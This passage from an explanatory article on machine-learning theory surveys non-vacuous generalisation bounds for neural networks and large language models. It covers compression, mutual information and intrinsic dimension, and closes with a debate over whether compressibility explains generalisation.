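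The guarantee covers only the compressed network. For CIFAR-10, that network takes up 1.2 kilobytes, which makes the square-root term about 0.26. The full bound is 58.2%, so the compressed network must misclassify roughly 30% of its training images, whereas an ordinary network can fit nearly all of them.

### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Two assumptions of the bound fail here, because tokens in a text are not independent and this loss has no upper limit.

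Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the first problem by treating whole documents as the independent examples. For the second, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution. With a share α of uniform guessing and V possible tokens, losses measured in bits span a range of at most

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α),

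and the square-root term is multiplied by Δ. To shorten the description, they combined random subspaces with low-rank updates, which write the change in each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices.

In a version that samples fixed-length sequences from a finite collection of text, their bound is 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 4,400, instead of 1 in 50,000, for the correct token. The bound on how often the model's top choice is wrong is 96.17%. According to the follow-up paper, these compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

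*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token, rather than each document, as an example. Its proof replaces the assumption of independent examples with the fact that, given the preceding text, each token's loss differs from its expected value by zero on average. With so many more examples, ordinary rounding of the weights compresses the model enough for a non-vacuous bound. Lotfi and colleagues obtained such bounds for LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per weight, the model's description takes 140 billion bits. With α = 0.1 for illustration and 32,000 possible tokens, the penalty is about 3.6 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15 bits for guessing uniformly at random.

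The token-level guarantee bounds the expected loss if the next token after each context in the data were redrawn. It does not cover new contexts. Memorising the data is still not enough to make this loss low, because a redrawn token can differ from the original.

Developers often train language models on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a given amount of computing. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a bound for this case. Apart from a term for the variance of the loss, the penalty in natural-log units is

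K·ln V + √(2K),

where K is 0.693 times the number of bits in the description per training token. At 4 bits per weight, K is 0.139 for a model of any size, and the penalty is about 2.0 when V is 50,257. Guessing has a loss of 10.8. The bound still improves with scale, because larger models lose less from rounding and their loss varies less from token to token.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found descriptions of about 1 bit per weight, which would reduce this penalty to about 0.6. These descriptions encode how the model was trained instead of listing its weights. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model trained on real data selects one. The description records only the index of the selected text. The number of bits this takes is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, so it is close to zero when their predictions agree.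 Anyone with these indices and the random seed can repeat the student's training without the teacher.

The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even assuming the rounding loses no accuracy. For a fixed loss, larger models also had shorter descriptions. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose as the description grew. However, the guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher, and the method can't start from a finished model alone.

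*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends compression bounds to a later stage of training, in which a model learns from automatically checked answers. This is difficult because the model's behaviour affects which examples it learns from.

### Projection and dimension in newer theory

Random projection of weights can also improve a bound when it is used only in the proof. One family of bounds pairs the training set with a ghost sample and assigns examples to the two by coin toss, as in Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proof. **Conditional mutual information** (CMI) measures how much someone who can see all 2n examples can learn about the tosses from the trained model. For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap between true and training error is at most √(2·CMI/n). If every toss can be recovered from the model, the bound is 1.18, which is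 vacuous.

Researchers have constructed convex learning problems on which such bounds fail to shrink as n grows. In some of these problems, the number of weights increases faster than n⁴. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025), Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi randomly project the trained weights to a few dimensions and round them. Their bound uses the information in the compressed weights, plus a term for how much the generalisation gap changes under compression. On the same convex problems, this bound shrinks as 1/√n. They also show that for every learner that memorises its training data, another learner generalises comparably well without memorising.

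*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) gives intrinsic dimension a formal mathematical definition. The intrinsic dimension of the set of all weight settings that solve the training problem is the smallest d′ for which a random d′-dimensional flat subspace, shifted by a random amount, meets the set with probability 1. With three weights, if the solutions form a plane, a random line is enough and the intrinsic dimension is 1. If they form a sphere, both random lines and random planes can miss it, so the intrinsic dimension is 3.

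They calculated the intrinsic dimension for data generated by a small "teacher" network with D inputs and R hidden units, and a learner network with M hidden units. With unlimited data and D of at least 5, it is between R(D − 2) + M and R(D + 1) + M. For D = 10, R = 20 and M = 100, that is 260 to 320, although the learner has 1,200 weights. The VC dimension of the learner's class is the same for every teacher.

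In experiments with 10 inputs, gradient descent succeeded at a dimension within the predicted range. With 30 or 50 inputs it needed more dimensions than the range's upper limit, probably because a subspace can contain a solution that training fails to find. A drawback of the definition is that any bounded set of solutions has the maximum intrinsic dimension, so choosing the solutions with the shortest weight vectors raises the intrinsic dimension to the number of weights. Araya and colleagues suggest requiring only a high probability that the subspace meets the set.

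Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained network its own capacity without rounding or encoding it. They measure how much prior probability lies on networks that behave similarly, instead of on one exact network. Up to constants and logarithms, and under some simplifying conditions, the gap is at most the square root of

(1/n) × the sum over layers of (inputs + outputs) × effective dimension.

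The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a layer's inputs vary appreciably. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but it contributes only about 20,000 to the sum if its inputs vary in only 10 directions. In the experiments of Li and Xu, training reduced the effective dimension of the features, and the overall complexity fell as networks grew. The network learns this dimensionality reduction from the data, and the bound takes that learning into account. But the version of the theorem that needs no further conditions also depends on the unknown data distribution, so calculating the bound from the training set alone requires an extra assumption. Li and Xu leave open when that assumption holds.

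### Does compression explain generalisation?

Lotfi and colleagues argued in 2022 that compressibility alone can explain many aspects of generalisation in neural networks. On this view, the classical theory was right, but VC dimension was the wrong measure of capacity for networks. Their formula is close to the bound for a finite class, and shuffling labels or pixels changes its values in the right direction.

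*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) disputes this. It argues that a bound built on a compressed network with a high training error measures the quality of the compression and doesn't explain why the original network generalises. It also finds that the KL term in the 2022 bounds hardly changes with the size of the training set, although a good measure should reflect how the problem changes with more data. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledged another weakness of the 2022 bounds, which on CIFAR-10 were tightest for networks with only slightly more weights than training images, although larger networks usually predict better.

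Qiu and colleagues answer the objection about size, since their bounds improve as models grow. They do not close the gap between the compressed model and the original, so the sceptics are right that these bounds do not yet explain the networks people use. However, the random-label experiment is evidence only against measures of the whole class, and description length passes that test.

Even a tight bound for the original network would not explain why training finds compressible solutions among the many that fit the data. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples, does not seem to be necessary, although it is a popular explanation. Lotfi and colleagues obtained similar bounds when they trained on all examples at once. Their best bounds on MNIST were 11.6% with random batches and 11.2% without, and for a larger network on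 CIFAR-10 they were 74.7% and 75.3%.
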